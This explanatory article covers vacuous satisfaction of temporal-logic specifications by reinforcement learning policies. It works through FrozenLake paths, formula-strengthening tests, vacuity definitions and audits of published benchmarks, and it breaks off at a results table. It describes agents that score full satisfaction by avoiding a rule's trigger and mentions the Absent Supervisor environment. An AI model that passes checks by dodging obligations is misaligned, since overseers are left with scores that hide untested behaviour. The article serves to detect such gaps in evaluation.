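# Vacuous satisfaction of temporal-logic specifications by reinforcement learning policies

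## How a policy can satisfy a rule that never applied to it

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as possible. The result is a policy, a learned or computed rule for choosing actions. Someone has to write the reward first, and *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes that job as tedious and error-prone. The tutorial's alternative is to state what the agent should do as a formula in a formal logic. The formula can then supply the reward, or a designer can keep it out of training and use it only as a test.

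Requirements for an agent's behavior are usually written in temporal logic, which is propositional logic plus a few operators for time. It can express rules such as "never step in a hole" or "whenever the alarm sounds, call the front desk at some later point". A formula that states such requirements is called a specification, and each requirement in it is a clause. A computer can check whether a given run of the agent meets the specification.

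Because the rule says "whenever", the clause about the front desk holds if the alarm never sounds, no matter what the agent would have done. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction, meaning that the formula is true but some part of it does not affect whether it is true. Engineers who verify hardware and software have had methods for detecting it since the late 1990s, but they normally apply them to a fixed design. A learned policy can affect whether the alarm sounds, and may have learned to avoid it. Most of the direct evidence on learned policies comes from *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026), a single-author preprint whose environments are small enough for a computer to calculate every probability exactly.

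### From an episode to a trace

The standard model of an agent's environment is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r$, and a distribution $d_0$ over starting states. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Bacchiani also sets a horizon $H$, the number of moves after which every episode stops.

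A labelling function $L$ connects states to logic by assigning each state a set of atomic propositions, which are simple statements such as *goal* or *hole* that are true in that state. A formula can refer only to these labels. It can't refer to coordinates or rewards unless someone has turned them into labels, so two squares with the same labels are interchangeable for the purposes of the specification.

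One episode is a sequence of states and actions, $s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_H$. Its trace is what remains after replacing each state by its labels and dropping the actions:

$$\tau = (L(s_0), L(s_1), \dots, L(s_H)).$$

A policy $\pi$ assigns a probability to each action in each state (and at each time step, when the horizon is finite). Running the policy repeatedly therefore produces a distribution over traces. The task reward $r$ comes with the environment and does not depend on the specification. The return is the sum of the task reward over an episode.

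### Four temporal operators

Because episodes end, the logic in use here is linear temporal logic over finite traces, or LTLf. It has the familiar "not" (¬), "and" (∧) and "or" (∨), and four operators that look along the trace. Suppose the current step is $i$ and the last step is $H$. Then, for any formulas $\psi$ and $\chi$:

- X ψ ("next") holds if $i < H$ and ψ holds at step $i+1$.
- F ψ ("eventually") holds if ψ holds at some step from $i$ to $H$.
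- G ψ ("always") holds if ψ holds at every step from $i$ to $H$.
- ψ U χ ("until") holds if χ holds at some step $j$ from $i$ to $H$, and ψ holds at every step from $i$ up to but not including $j$.

A trace satisfies a formula, written $\tau \models \varphi$, if the formula holds at step 0. Plain LTL, the older logic, uses infinite traces. Every step has a next step, so X never fails because the trace has ended. A requirement that something eventually happen, written with F, can go unmet forever without any finite stretch of behaviour refuting it. On a finite trace, the requirement must be met by step $H$.

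Most of the trouble comes from the pattern G(*a* → F *b*), which means that whenever *a* occurs, *b* occurs at the same step or later. Here *a* is the trigger, the condition that brings the clause's requirement into force. The arrow is shorthand for "¬*a* or F *b*", so the implication is true at every step where *a* is false, whether or not *b* occurs. A trace in which *a* never occurs therefore satisfies the clause at every step.

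The number that people usually report is the satisfaction probability, the probability that an episode generated by the policy satisfies the specification:

$$P_{\text{sat}}(\pi,\varphi) = \Pr_{\tau \sim \pi}[\tau \models \varphi].$$

A monitor is a program that checks whether an episode satisfies the specification. It reads the labels one step at a time and tracks what the rest of the episode must still satisfy. When the episode ends, the monitor accepts or rejects it. The fraction accepted over many episodes is an estimate of $P_{\text{sat}}$. In a small enough environment, one can calculate the probability exactly by pairing each state with each possible state of the monitor and treating the pairs as the states of a larger Markov decision process. Bacchiani uses this exact method.

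### Two paths across a frozen lake

FrozenLake is a stock teaching environment in reinforcement learning. The agent stands on a grid, must reach a goal square, and must stay out of holes in the ice. Bacchiani uses a deterministic version, in which the agent always moves where it means to, with an optional activation square labelled *act* and another square labelled *reset*. The specification is

$$\varphi = \mathsf{F}\,\mathit{goal} \;\land\; \mathsf{G}\,\neg\mathit{hole} \;\land\; \mathsf{G}(\mathit{act} \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,\mathit{reset}).$$

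In words: reach the goal, never enter a hole, and if you ever step on the activation square, visit the reset square afterwards.

Two paths lead from start to goal in eight moves without touching a hole. One crosses *act* and later *reset*, while the other never enters *act*. Both satisfy $\varphi$ and earn the same task return, so a policy that always takes the first path and one that always takes the second have the same satisfaction probability (1), return and number of moves.

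| Clause | Path through *act* | Path around *act* |
|---|---|---|
| F *goal* | true, the path ends there | true, the path ends there |
| G ¬*hole* | true, no hole entered | true, no hole entered |
| G(*act* → F *reset*) | true, because the agent visits *reset* | true, because *act* never happens |

The monitor starts each path with all of $\varphi$ outstanding. On the path through *act*, stepping on the activation square changes the outstanding formula to $\varphi$ ∧ F *reset*, so the agent must now visit *reset* before the path ends. That visit returns the formula to $\varphi$, and F *goal* drops out when the agent reaches the goal. On the path around *act*, the formula doesn't change until the goal. A log of the monitor's internal states would therefore distinguish the two paths, but the final verdict is a single bit that is the same for both.

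Suppose *reset* became impossible to reach. Only the path around *act* would still satisfy the specification. The formal test for vacuity builds on this difference. Bacchiani found that some learned policies go around *act* and others go through it, and that the proportion varies with the reward used in training.

The score of the policy that goes around *act* doesn't depend on what it would do on the activation square. A policy has an action for every state, including those it never visits, and changing the actions for unvisited states doesn't alter any episode. Suppose two policies both go around *act*, but if placed on the activation square, one would head for *reset* while the other would walk straight to the goal and break the rule. Their traces are the same, so their satisfaction probabilities are the same, and running more episodes from the usual start can't distinguish them.

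One line of probability makes the point general. Let $T$ be the event that the trigger occurs at least once in an episode. Then

$$P_{\text{sat}} = \Pr(\neg T)\,\Pr(\tau \models \varphi \mid \neg T) + \Pr(T)\,\Pr(\tau \models \varphi \mid T).$$

A reviewer cares about the last factor, how often the agent complies once the rule applies. If $\Pr(T)$ is zero, that factor is undefined. If $\Pr(T)$ is small, the factor has little effect on the total. In a hypothetical example, the trigger occurs in 2 of 1,000 episodes, the policy breaks the rule both times, and all else goes well. The satisfaction probability is still 0.998, which most people would be happy to publish.

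The untested behaviour appears only when the trigger occurs, which tends to happen after something has changed. For example, somebody blocks the way around, the agent starts from a different square, or the ice becomes slippery and a move meant for the neighbouring square lands on *act*. Bacchiani therefore advises engineers to add scenarios that force the trigger before they deploy such a policy.

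### Avoided, fixed or redundant

A policy can satisfy a specification with high probability even if the specification contributed little or nothing to the policy's good behavior. This can happen in at least three ways, which Bacchiani distinguishes and which require different responses.

The policy may have avoided the situation that the clause governs. A commuter told to stop at every red light never breaks the rule if her route has no traffic lights, but her record doesn't show whether she would stop at a red one. The same is true of the policy that goes around *act*. Avoidance is not always a fault. Some rules exist to make an action unattractive ("if you break it, you pay for it"), and then staying away is what the rule's writer hoped for. The formula alone doesn't show whether avoidance was intended.

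The environment may also guarantee that a policy satisfies a rule. For example, a household rule may forbid opening the washing machine in the middle of a cycle, but if the machine locks its own door, even careless people will obey. Crediting the policy for obeying would be a mistake, though a fairly harmless one as long as the lock works. If the lock is faulty or the machine is different, it matters again whether the policy would leave the door closed on its own.

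The task reward may also already produce the behaviour that a rule requires. For example, a courier earns a fee for each parcel delivered and has a written rule to collect the parcel before driving to the customer. The courier would do the same without the rule, because arriving empty-handed earns no fee. This case has to be measured differently from the commuter's, because the courier's rule applies on every trip and the courier always complies, so an inspection of the traces would find the clause in full use. Showing that the rule is redundant takes a training experiment to find out what the courier would have learned without it. Avoidance is visible in the traces because the trigger never occurs, but finding out whether the environment left any choice requires examining what other policies could have done in it.

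The cases can overlap. A task reward for speed may be why the policy avoids a trigger that would force it to take a detour.

### What published evaluations report

Bacchiani describes satisfaction probability alongside task return as the standard summary in this field. Two recent publications illustrate evaluation in practice. Both concern agents that receive a new formula at test time and must satisfy it without further training.

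Guo, İşik and colleagues (2026) ran five existing methods on *SpecRLBench*, their benchmark of 19 environment variants, from letter grids to a simulated robot arm. For tasks with an end, they report the success rate (the share of episodes that satisfy the formula), the violation rate (the share that break a safety constraint), the remainder that run out of time, and the mean number of steps in successful episodes. For tasks with no end, they report the violation rate and the mean number of visits to accepting states. These states belong to the automaton, a small state machine built from the formula to track progress; an infinite trace satisfies the formula if the automaton visits an accepting state infinitely often. Each figure is an average over a group of formulas, with 5 training seeds and 100 episodes per seed. On the response tasks in the coloured-zone environment, for instance, the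 method GenZ-LTL averaged 55.84 accepting visits with a violation rate of 0.05, compared with 43.87 and 0.32 for DeepLTL.

None of these is a figure per clause. The violation rate comes closest, since it separates breaking a prohibition from failing to finish. In one family of tasks it even isolates a single clause, more or less by accident. A typical response formula in the benchmark is

$$\mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{blue} \;\land\; \mathsf{G}(\mathit{blue} \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,\mathit{green}) \;\land\; \mathsf{G}\,\neg(\mathit{yellow} \lor \mathit{magenta}),$$

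where GF *blue* means "visit blue again and again, without end". No finite run can refute the promise that green will come eventually, so a recorded violation of this formula can only mean that the agent entered yellow or magenta.

The same formula begins with GF *blue*, which requires the agent to visit blue infinitely often and so triggers the middle clause. An agent therefore cannot satisfy the whole formula by avoiding blue. Every response formula that Guo and colleagues list has this structure, which guards against vacuity whether or not anyone intended it to. Other formulas in the benchmark can still contain parts that have no effect on the result. For example, given a task to reach "blue or magenta", an agent may always go to blue, and its success rate is the same whether or not it could reach magenta.

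DeepLTL is the subject of the other publication. Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, trained agents to follow sequences of things to reach and things to avoid, and extracted such sequences from the automaton of whatever formula came up at test time. They tested 16 complex formulas for tasks with an end and report each formula separately, which is already finer than a group average: success rate and mean steps, over 5 seeds and 500 episodes per seed. Again there is nothing per clause. Three of the 16 contain an implication whose trigger the agent can avoid, and one of those repays a closer look. On a grid of letters, the task is

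$$\big((a \lor b \lor c \lor d) \rightarrow \mathsf{F}(e \land \mathsf{F}(f \land \mathsf{F}\,g))\big) \;\mathsf{U}\; (h \land \mathsf{F}\,i).$$

The task requires the agent to reach *h* and then *i*. If it steps on any of the letters *a* to *d* before reaching *h*, it must also visit *e*, *f* and *g*, in that order. An agent that avoids *a* to *d* therefore has to visit only two letters instead of five. DeepLTL and an older method, GCRL-LTL, both have a success rate of 1.00 on this task, but DeepLTL takes 9.48 steps on average and GCRL-LTL takes 25.63.

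Rough arithmetic on the published averages suggests why. In a separate test that required visiting twelve letters in order, DeepLTL needed 43.33 steps and GCRL-LTL 60.15, or about 3.6 and 5.0 steps per letter. At those rates, DeepLTL would need around 7 steps for two letters and 18 for five, while GCRL-LTL would need 10 and 25. The figures fit a DeepLTL agent that mostly avoids the trigger and a GCRL-LTL agent that mostly sets it off and then meets the resulting obligation, like the two paths on the lake. This is an inference from averages that Jackermeier and Abate do not make, and GCRL-LTL may be slow on this formula for another reason. Counting the episodes in which the agent touched *a*, *b*, *c* or *d* would settle the question.

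Agents of this type can also be expected to avoid obligations, because Jackermeier and Abate chose a training objective that discounts reward at every time step so that agents finish quickly. When an obligation is avoidable and the way around it is short, the fastest agent never triggers it. The results also treat a lower mean number of steps as better, so an agent that avoids the obligation looks better than one that meets it. That measure is sensible for a study of efficiency, but a different one is needed to show whether the agent can meet the obligation.

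One of Jackermeier and Abate's infinite-horizon tasks shows a subtler version. The formula G((*green* ∨ *yellow*) → F *blue*) ∧ FG(*green* ∨ *magenta*) requires the agent to eventually stay in green or magenta permanently, and to visit blue after any contact with green or yellow. Staying in green would always require another visit to blue, so the agent has to settle in magenta. The first clause therefore rules out green as a final region even if the agent never enters green, yellow or blue. Jackermeier and Abate report how long the agent stays in the target region (570 steps on average for DeepLTL), but this figure does not show whether the agent ever entered green or yellow and so had to visit blue.

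Posada-Moreno, Langbort and Trimpe applied a finer-grained reporting method, Rule Status Assessment, to a reinforcement learning agent. It characterises the agent's behaviour against temporal-logic rules at individual time steps, and they present it as a substantial supplement to the reward signal. Without such a method, a reviewer has to read the formula and watch the agent, and people are not good at that. In *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) had people judge robot policies against specifications in signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL for continuous signals. Participants' accuracy averaged 65%, even with a teaching method meant to improve it.

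## Testing whether part of a formula matters

The standard test for vacuity replaces one part of a formula with true or false, whichever makes the formula harder to satisfy, and checks the same trace again. If the trace still satisfies the formula, the replaced part did not affect the result on that trace. A program can repeat this for every part of a specification, so nobody has to read the formula and watch the agent.

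Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010), in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic*, trace the idea back to Beatty and Bryant, who in 1994 described antecedent failure, in which an implication holds only because its "if" part is never true. In 1997 Beer and colleagues extended this to any subformula, meaning any part of a formula that is itself a formula. On their definition, a system satisfies a formula vacuously if one could replace some subformula with any other formula and the system would still satisfy the result. Nobody can try every possible replacement, but for a single occurrence of a subformula, trying one well-chosen constant is enough.

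### One replacement on two paths

The test has four steps.

1. Pick an occurrence, which is one particular appearance of a subformula. If *reset* appears twice in a formula, it has two occurrences.
2. Find its polarity by counting the negations above it. An even number makes the occurrence positive and an odd number makes it negative. The left side of an implication counts as one negation, because *a* → *b* is shorthand for ¬*a* ∨ *b*.
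3. Replace a positive occurrence with false, or a negative one with true. The result is the strengthened formula.
4. Check the trace against the strengthened formula.

One constant can stand in for every other replacement because of how polarity works. Making a positive occurrence true at more steps can only help the formula. False is true at no steps, so if the trace satisfies the formula with false in that position, it satisfies the formula with anything else there too. For a positive occurrence ψ,

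$$\varphi[\psi \leftarrow \text{false}] \;\Rightarrow\; \varphi \;\Rightarrow\; \varphi[\psi \leftarrow \text{true}],$$

and for a negative occurrence the two constants trade places. According to Armoni, Fix and colleagues, in *Enhanced Vacuity Detection in Linear Temporal Logic*, Kupferman and Vardi built this observation into a general method for temporal logic. The price is modest, since each occurrence needs only one more check of the kind that the original formula needed.

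Bacchiani carries the test over to learned policies by applying it to each trace separately. A trace exercises an occurrence if it satisfies the specification and fails the strengthened formula:

$$I(\psi,\tau) = 1 \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \tau \models \varphi \;\text{ and }\; \tau \not\models \text{strengthen}(\varphi,\psi).$$

Software testers use the same reasoning in mutation testing, where they make a small change to a program and rerun the tests. If every test still passes, the tests have not shown that the changed line matters.

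Take the FrozenLake specification, F *goal* ∧ G ¬*hole* ∧ G(*act* → F *reset*), and the label *reset*. No negation stands above it and it is on the right of the arrow, so it is positive and the constant is false. F false can never hold, which turns *act* → F false into ¬*act*. The strengthened formula is therefore

$$\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{goal} \;\land\; \mathsf{G}\,\neg\mathit{hole} \;\land\; \mathsf{G}\,\neg\mathit{act}.$$

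The path around *act* satisfies this formula, so it did not need *reset* to comply with the rule. The path through *act* fails, so it complied with the rule only because the agent visited *reset*. This check distinguishes the two paths even though they had the same return, length and satisfaction probability.

The result depends on which label one replaces. *Act* is on the left of the arrow, so its polarity is negative and one replaces it with true. The clause becomes G(true → F *reset*), or G F *reset*. At the last step of a finite trace, F *reset* holds only if the agent is standing on *reset*, and both paths end on the goal square. Both therefore fail the strengthened formula, and both count as exercising *act*. This is correct in one sense for the path around *act*, because if *act* had been true, the agent would have had to visit *reset*. But a reviewer wants to know whether the agent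 ever had to visit *reset*, and testing that requires replacing the label in the consequent, the right side of the arrow.

The table gives the result for each of the four labels in the specification. Bacchiani works through only the *reset* row, and the others follow from the same definition.

| Label replaced | Constant | Its clause becomes | Path through *act* | Path around *act* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
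| *goal* | false | F false, impossible | exercised | exercised |
| *hole* | true | G ¬true, impossible | exercised | exercised |
| *act* | true | G F *reset* | exercised | exercised |
| *reset* | false | G ¬*act* | exercised | not exercised |

The letter-grid task from Jackermeier and Abate's evaluation responds to the same treatment. An agent that steps on *a*, *b*, *c* or *d* before reaching *h* must visit *e*, *f* and *g* in order. Replacing *e* with false makes that whole errand impossible and leaves

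$$\neg(a \lor b \lor c \lor d) \;\mathsf{U}\; (h \land \mathsf{F}\,i).$$

An episode that succeeds and satisfies this formula did so without the errand. Checking both agents' logged episodes against the formula would show whether DeepLTL's runs were shorter because it avoided the obligation. Replacing *f* or *g* gives the same formula, so one check covers all three letters.

The test is uninformative if the replaced piece is too large. Replacing the entire implication *act* → F *reset* with false turns the clause into G false, so every successful trace counts as exercising it. Armoni and colleagues note that testing the smallest pieces is enough for a yes-or-no answer, because if a subformula has no effect, neither does any part of it. They still prefer to test larger pieces as well, because the results are easier to read. In one of their processor designs at Intel, a wrong assumption about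 the environment had fixed a signal at false. Replacing the larger expression that contained the signal gave a short formula that made the mistake obvious, while replacing a single signal deep inside the same property gave a formula that was hard to follow.

Hardware verifiers apply the test to all possible runs of a design at once. If any run satisfies the original formula but fails the strengthened one, a model checker (a program that checks a formula against every run) can print that run. Verifiers call it an interesting witness because it is a concrete example of the requirement taking effect. The path through *act* would be one. A single witness is enough to show that the clause matters, however rare such runs are. That standard is too lenient for a policy that avoids *act* 999 times in 1,000, so Bacchiani replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a probability.

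### Bare prohibitions always count as exercised

The *hole* row of the table shows a limit of the test. Replacing *hole* with true in G ¬*hole* treats every square as a hole. No trace can satisfy the resulting formula, so the test counts the prohibition as exercised in every successful episode.

If all the holes were removed from the map, the agent could wander at random and never break the rule. Its successful traces would still fail the strengthened formula, so the prohibition would still count as exercised every time. The test therefore gives the same result for a policy that steers between holes and for one that has never been near a hole.

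F *goal* has the same property, but it does less harm there because a trace must visit the goal to satisfy F *goal*, while a prohibition can be satisfied without any event. Bacchiani flags occurrences that the preprint calls root-necessary as sanity checks rather than treating them as ordinary evidence. Both *goal* and *hole* are root-necessary. In 173 published specifications for reinforcement learning, Bacchiani flagged 1,297 of 4,526 occurrences this way, or about 29%.

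Replacing *hole* with false, the other constant, doesn't fix the test either. The clause becomes G ¬false, which is always true, so the prohibition disappears from the specification. Any trace that satisfied the full specification also satisfies the shorter one, so deleting a clause can never change the verdict on a single successful trace.

Some prohibitions come with a trigger, and then the test regains its use. One of Bacchiani's grid tasks has the clause

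$$\mathsf{G}(\mathit{bomb\_streak\_3} \rightarrow \mathsf{X}\,\neg\mathit{bomb\_contact}),$$

which forbids contact with a bomb on the step after a dangerous streak. Replacing *bomb_contact* with true gives G ¬*bomb_streak_3*. A trace satisfies that exactly when no dangerous streak occurred, so the test can tell an agent that got out of trouble from one that was never in it. For a prohibition without a trigger, someone has to find out whether the forbidden state was within reach, and no amount of rewriting the formula will reveal that.

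An impossible strengthened formula can also mean that the tested part matters. In the response tasks from Guo and colleagues' benchmark, GF *blue* forces the trigger of G(*blue* → F *green*). Replacing *green* with false turns that clause into G ¬*blue*, which contradicts GF *blue*. Here too, every successful run counts as exercising the occurrence, but the agent does go to green after blue. When the strengthened formula is impossible, a reviewer therefore has to check which part of the specification makes it impossible.

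### When a label appears more than once

Each occurrence of a label has its own polarity. A label that appears twice may be positive in one place and negative in the other, and then neither true nor false is the replacement that makes the whole formula hardest to satisfy.

The usual example comes from branching-time logic, in which a formula describes all the ways a system might continue from a state. A means "on every continuation", so AX *p* says that *p* holds in every possible next state. The formula

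$$(\mathsf{AX}\,p) \lor (\mathsf{AX}\,\neg p)$$

says that the present state settles the next value of *p*: it will be true whatever happens, or false whatever happens. Replace *p* with true throughout and the left half holds in any system. Replace it with false and the right half does. By the test with constants, *p* therefore never matters. Yet the formula is about nothing else, and it fails in any state from which one continuation leads to *p* and another does not.

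The same thing happens on single traces. Suppose the rule G(*alarm* → G *alarm*) says that once an alarm sounds, it must stay on until the end of the episode. Replacing both occurrences of *alarm* with true gives a formula that always holds, and so does replacing both with false. But a trace in which the alarm starts and then stops breaks the original rule. Substituting constants doesn't reveal this because a constant never changes over time, and only a change from true to false can break the rule.

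Testing one occurrence at a time gives sensible answers here. Replacing the second occurrence with false turns the rule into G ¬*alarm*, which a trace satisfies only if the alarm never sounds. Bacchiani's audit tests occurrences separately and records the polarity and position of each, which is necessary because some of its formulas repeat labels. In a water-tank task, for instance, a controller that switches from open to closed must stay closed for two further steps, so *closed_mode* appears in both the trigger and the requirement.

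Armoni and colleagues show that testing each occurrence separately can also miss irrelevant parts of a formula. In *p* → *p*, the occurrences of *p* taken together are irrelevant, because everything implies itself, but each can matter separately, since true → *p* and *p* → false can both fail. The opposite happens with *p* ∧ G(*q* → *p*) in a system where *q* is always false. The second *p* has no effect, but the two occurrences together do, because the formula also requires *p* at the first step. They conclude that a thorough checker should test both individual occurrences and whole subformulas, and let the user decide which alerts to ignore.

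Testing a whole subformula requires deciding what may replace it. The IBM definition, called syntactic vacuity, allows any formula in the logic, but its verdicts can change for irrelevant reasons. In a system with a single state that loops to itself, every formula over the system's labels has the same value forever, so no replacement for *p* can break (AX *p*) ∨ (AX ¬*p*), and *p* counts as irrelevant. If we add a label *q* that varies freely and has no connection to *p*, substituting *q* for *p* gives a formula that fails, so *p* counts as relevant. Adding an operator to the logic, such as "in the previous step", can also change a verdict. In reinforcement learning, people choose the labels by hand, so a definition that depends on labels the specification never mentions would be a nuisance.

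Armoni and colleagues proposed trace vacuity instead. Let *x* be any pattern of true and false along a run, independent of the labels and states. A subformula is irrelevant if every run satisfies the formula with *x* in its place, whatever the pattern. For the alarm rule, the pattern "true, then false" breaks the formula, so *alarm* matters, as it should. A model checker can test all patterns at once. It adds a switch to the system that may flip at every step, uses the switch's position as *x*, and checks the new formula on the combined system. For a single short trace, one could try every pattern. An eight-move path, for example, has nine steps and so 2⁹ = 512 patterns.

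Trace vacuity suits logics that describe one run at a time. Gurfinkel and Chechik found that it breaks down in branching time. Compare the one-state loop with a system that has two identical copies of that state and can move to either copy. No formula in the logic can tell the two systems apart. In the loop every moment has only one successor, so any pattern *x* leaves its next value settled, and *p* counts as irrelevant in (AX *p*) ∨ (AX ¬*p*). In the doubled system *x* can be true in one copy and false in the other, and *p* counts as relevant. Gurfinkel and Chechik's remedy, bisimulation vacuity, calls a subformula irrelevant only if it is irrelevant in every system whose behaviour matches step by step. (Two systems that match in this way are bisimilar.)

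The definitions differ considerably in how much computation they require. The table shows the requirements for a subformula with mixed polarity, and includes a fourth notion, structure vacuity, in which the replacement's truth value depends on the model's state.

| Notion | What may replace the subformula | Cost of the check |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic | any formula of the logic | Armoni and colleagues found no bound in either direction |
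| Structure | any set of states in the model | co-NP-complete in the size of the model, which they call completely impractical |
| Trace | any set of time points on a run | for LTL, linear in the size of the model and exponential in the length of the formula |
| Bisimulation | any set of states, in every bisimilar model | EXPTIME-complete for CTL, 2EXPTIME-complete for CTL*; in the class of ordinary model checking for formulas in LTL or ACTL* that the system satisfies |

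CTL and CTL* are the main branching-time logics, and ACTL* is the part of CTL* that allows "for all continuations" but not "for some continuation". EXPTIME-complete problems can take time exponential in the size of the input, and 2EXPTIME-complete problems can take doubly exponential time, so the general check is infeasible for large formulas.

Most people who audit a policy can ignore the rows that take the most computation. Bacchiani's specifications describe single runs, and for LTL the trace and bisimulation definitions agree. If a subformula occurs only once, or all its occurrences have the same polarity, all four definitions agree, and replacing it with a constant is enough to determine whether it matters.

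Testing labels one at a time can mislead even when no label repeats. Suppose the task is F *blue* ∨ F *magenta* and the agent visits both. Replacing *blue* with false leaves the formula true because the agent visited magenta, and replacing *magenta* leaves it true because the agent visited blue, so neither label appears to matter. Replacing both makes the formula false. An auditor who deletes every part that fails the test individually could therefore delete the whole task. Gurfinkel and Chechik studied such cases under the name mutual vacuity, in which a checker replaces several subformulas together.

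### Whether a vacuous pass is a problem

The IBM group had practical reasons for automating the test. Gurfinkel and Chechik quote its report that about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that "vacuous passes always point to a ..." in the design, the specification or the model of the environment. These claims summarize several years' work at one laboratory and don't come from a controlled count, but they persuaded other groups to build vacuity checkers.

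Shoham Ben-David, who co-wrote the IBM paper, and other colleagues later responded that users of these tools don't regard every detected vacuity as a problem. *Vacuity in practice* (Ben-David, Copty and colleagues, 2015) adds that some definitions of vacuity need algorithms that take a lot of computation, so an engineer may wait a long time for results that don't interest her.

Figures from Intel illustrate both complaints. Armoni and colleagues ran their checker on seven properties of real processor designs, chosen to illustrate performance. For one property, the original check took 611 seconds and four vacuity checks took 16,132 seconds, about 26 times as long. For another, the vacuity checks took only about 6% longer than the original check, but running them separately still roughly doubled the total time. For a third, the vacuity checks reached the time limit. The number of alerts also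 varied. Two properties produced none, while for another, 13 of 22 checks found a part that had no effect, and someone then has to review each of those 13 results.

The Intel group found the checks most useful for catching cases where engineers had mistakenly removed the behaviour that a specification governs. This sometimes happens when they prune a large design and add assumptions about its inputs to make it tractable. In other cases the checks only identified redundant parts of a specification, which is useful to know but seldom urgent.

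Ben-David and colleagues propose a narrower notion of vacuity, temporal antecedent failure, which extends antecedent failure to temporal logic. In their experience, this kind of vacuity always indicates a problem in the model, the environment or the property. They detect it and explain its cause using the automaton that a tool already builds for the original property, and they report a negligible increase in running time.

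Their "always" needs qualifying when the system is a learned policy. In the standard hardware example, "every request is eventually followed by an acknowledgment", the environment controls the requests, so if none ever arrives, somebody has probably modelled the environment wrongly. An agent on the frozen lake chooses whether to step on *act*, and the rule's author may have wanted it to stay away. The narrower notion still identifies the right cases to check first, because if a requirement's trigger never occurred, nobody has seen the policy meet that requirement.

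### Checking the formula before training

A formula φ is inherently vacuous in an occurrence of a subformula ψ if no possible trace satisfies φ but violates its strengthened form, strengthen(φ, ψ). The occurrence then makes no difference under any policy or in any environment. A solver can check for this before training by searching for a trace that satisfies φ ∧ ¬strengthen(φ, ψ).

Finite episodes make this easy to do by accident. Suppose an author wants each activation to lead to another one later and writes

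$$\mathsf{G}(\mathit{act} \rightarrow \mathsf{X}\,\mathsf{F}\,\mathit{act}).$$

This is a reasonable rule on infinite traces, where an agent can satisfy it by returning to *act* infinitely often. On a finite trace that visits *act*, one visit must be the last, and that visit breaks the rule, so only traces that never visit *act* satisfy the formula. Replacing the second *act* with false gives G ¬*act*, which is equivalent to the original on finite traces, so the solver finds no trace that satisfies one but not the other. An agent rewarded for satisfying this formula would learn to avoid the square that the formula's author wanted it to revisit.

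Suppose the author now drops the X and writes G(*act* → F *act*). F includes the present step, so every visit to *act* immediately satisfies F *act*, and the clause is a tautology, true of every trace. The replacement test on the second *act* does not reveal this. The strengthened clause is again G ¬*act*, and any trace that visits *act* satisfies the original but fails the strengthened version, so the occurrence counts as exercised. This is the temporal version of the *p* → *p* problem. Replacing both occurrences with the same arbitrary pattern does reveal the tautology, as does the simpler check of using the solver to search for a trace that violates the clause.

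Tautologies can also hide inside a larger formula. Gurfinkel and Chechik give the example

$$\mathsf{AG}\big(q \land ((\mathsf{EX}\,p) \lor (\mathsf{AX}\,\neg p))\big),$$

in which E means "on some continuation". In any state, *p* either holds in some next state or fails in all of them, so the inner disjunction is always true and the whole formula says only that *q* always holds. They prove that a formula containing a subformula that is always true or always false is vacuous, in every system, in any label that appears only inside that subformula.

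A specification has a different fault when some of its requirements already imply another. If the FrozenLake specification also included the clause ¬*hole* U *goal*, "no hole before the goal", the clause would exclude no further paths, because F *goal* already requires the agent to reach the goal and G ¬*hole* rules out holes throughout. Strengthening doesn't reveal this redundancy either. Replacing *hole* with true turns the clause into false U *goal*, which holds only if the agent starts on the goal square. Neither path on the lake starts there, so the strengthened clause fails on both, and the redundant clause counts as exercised on both.

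Deleting a clause is the right way to test whether the other clauses already imply it, although deletion is uninformative on a single successful trace. The solver looks for a trace that satisfies all the other clauses but violates the deleted one. If none exists, the clause is redundant. Gurfinkel and Chechik credit Chockler and Strichman with studying vacuity between several properties in this way, independently of any system. A redundant clause does little harm in training, but it can make reported results look better than they are, because a policy that satisfies "four out of four requirements" may have met only three distinct ones.

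Known facts about the labels sharpen these checks. Jackermeier and Abate's infinite-horizon task

$$\mathsf{G}\big((\mathit{green} \lor \mathit{yellow}) \rightarrow \mathsf{F}\,\mathit{blue}\big) \;\land\; \mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{G}(\mathit{green} \lor \mathit{magenta})$$

appears to offer the agent two regions to settle in, but the first clause rules out green as long as no spot lies in two coloured zones at once. Replacing the second *green* with false leaves FG *magenta*, and every satisfying run satisfies that as well. The second *green* is therefore inherently vacuous, given that the zones don't overlap. Jackermeier and Abate don't present the formula in these terms, and the idle label may be deliberate, since it obliges an agent to work out that green is a dead end. In a specification meant for deployment, the same pattern would more likely be a slip by an author who believed that green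 was acceptable.

The original FrozenLake specification passes all these checks. An agent can violate any one of its three clauses while satisfying the other two, and the path through *act* is a trace on which *reset* matters. If a policy satisfies this specification without exercising *reset*, the cause must be the policy, its training or the map.

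## Measuring vacuity in a trained policy

The replacement test gives a yes-or-no result for a single trace, but a policy can produce a different trace in every episode. Bacchiani therefore defines conditional vacuity as the share of a policy's satisfying episodes in which the tested occurrence did not affect satisfaction. This share is undefined if no episode satisfies the specification, so a reviewer has to check the satisfaction probability first.

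### Learners that never satisfy the specification

Bacchiani trained agents with the task reward and with two rewards that depend on the specification. The sparse acceptance reward is given once, at the end of an episode whose trace satisfies the specification. Acceptance-distance shaping adds intermediate rewards for moving closer to satisfaction and does not change which policies are optimal. The agents learned by Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated future rewards for each action in each situation and updates it after every move. Bacchiani raised the episode limit for each training run until the table matched the exact optimum or the run reached the largest limit.

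In SGW9, SGW15 and Absent Supervisor, some of these rewards failed to produce a policy that reliably satisfies the specification. SGW9, the task with the bomb clause, is a 9-by-9 grid on which the agent must also visit coloured squares in order and avoid the walls. SGW15 is a 15-by-9 grid with a similar task and a moving enemy, which the agent must later get away from if it comes near. Absent Supervisor comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of small environments that expose specific safety failures.

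| Environment | Task reward | Sparse acceptance reward | Acceptance-distance shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
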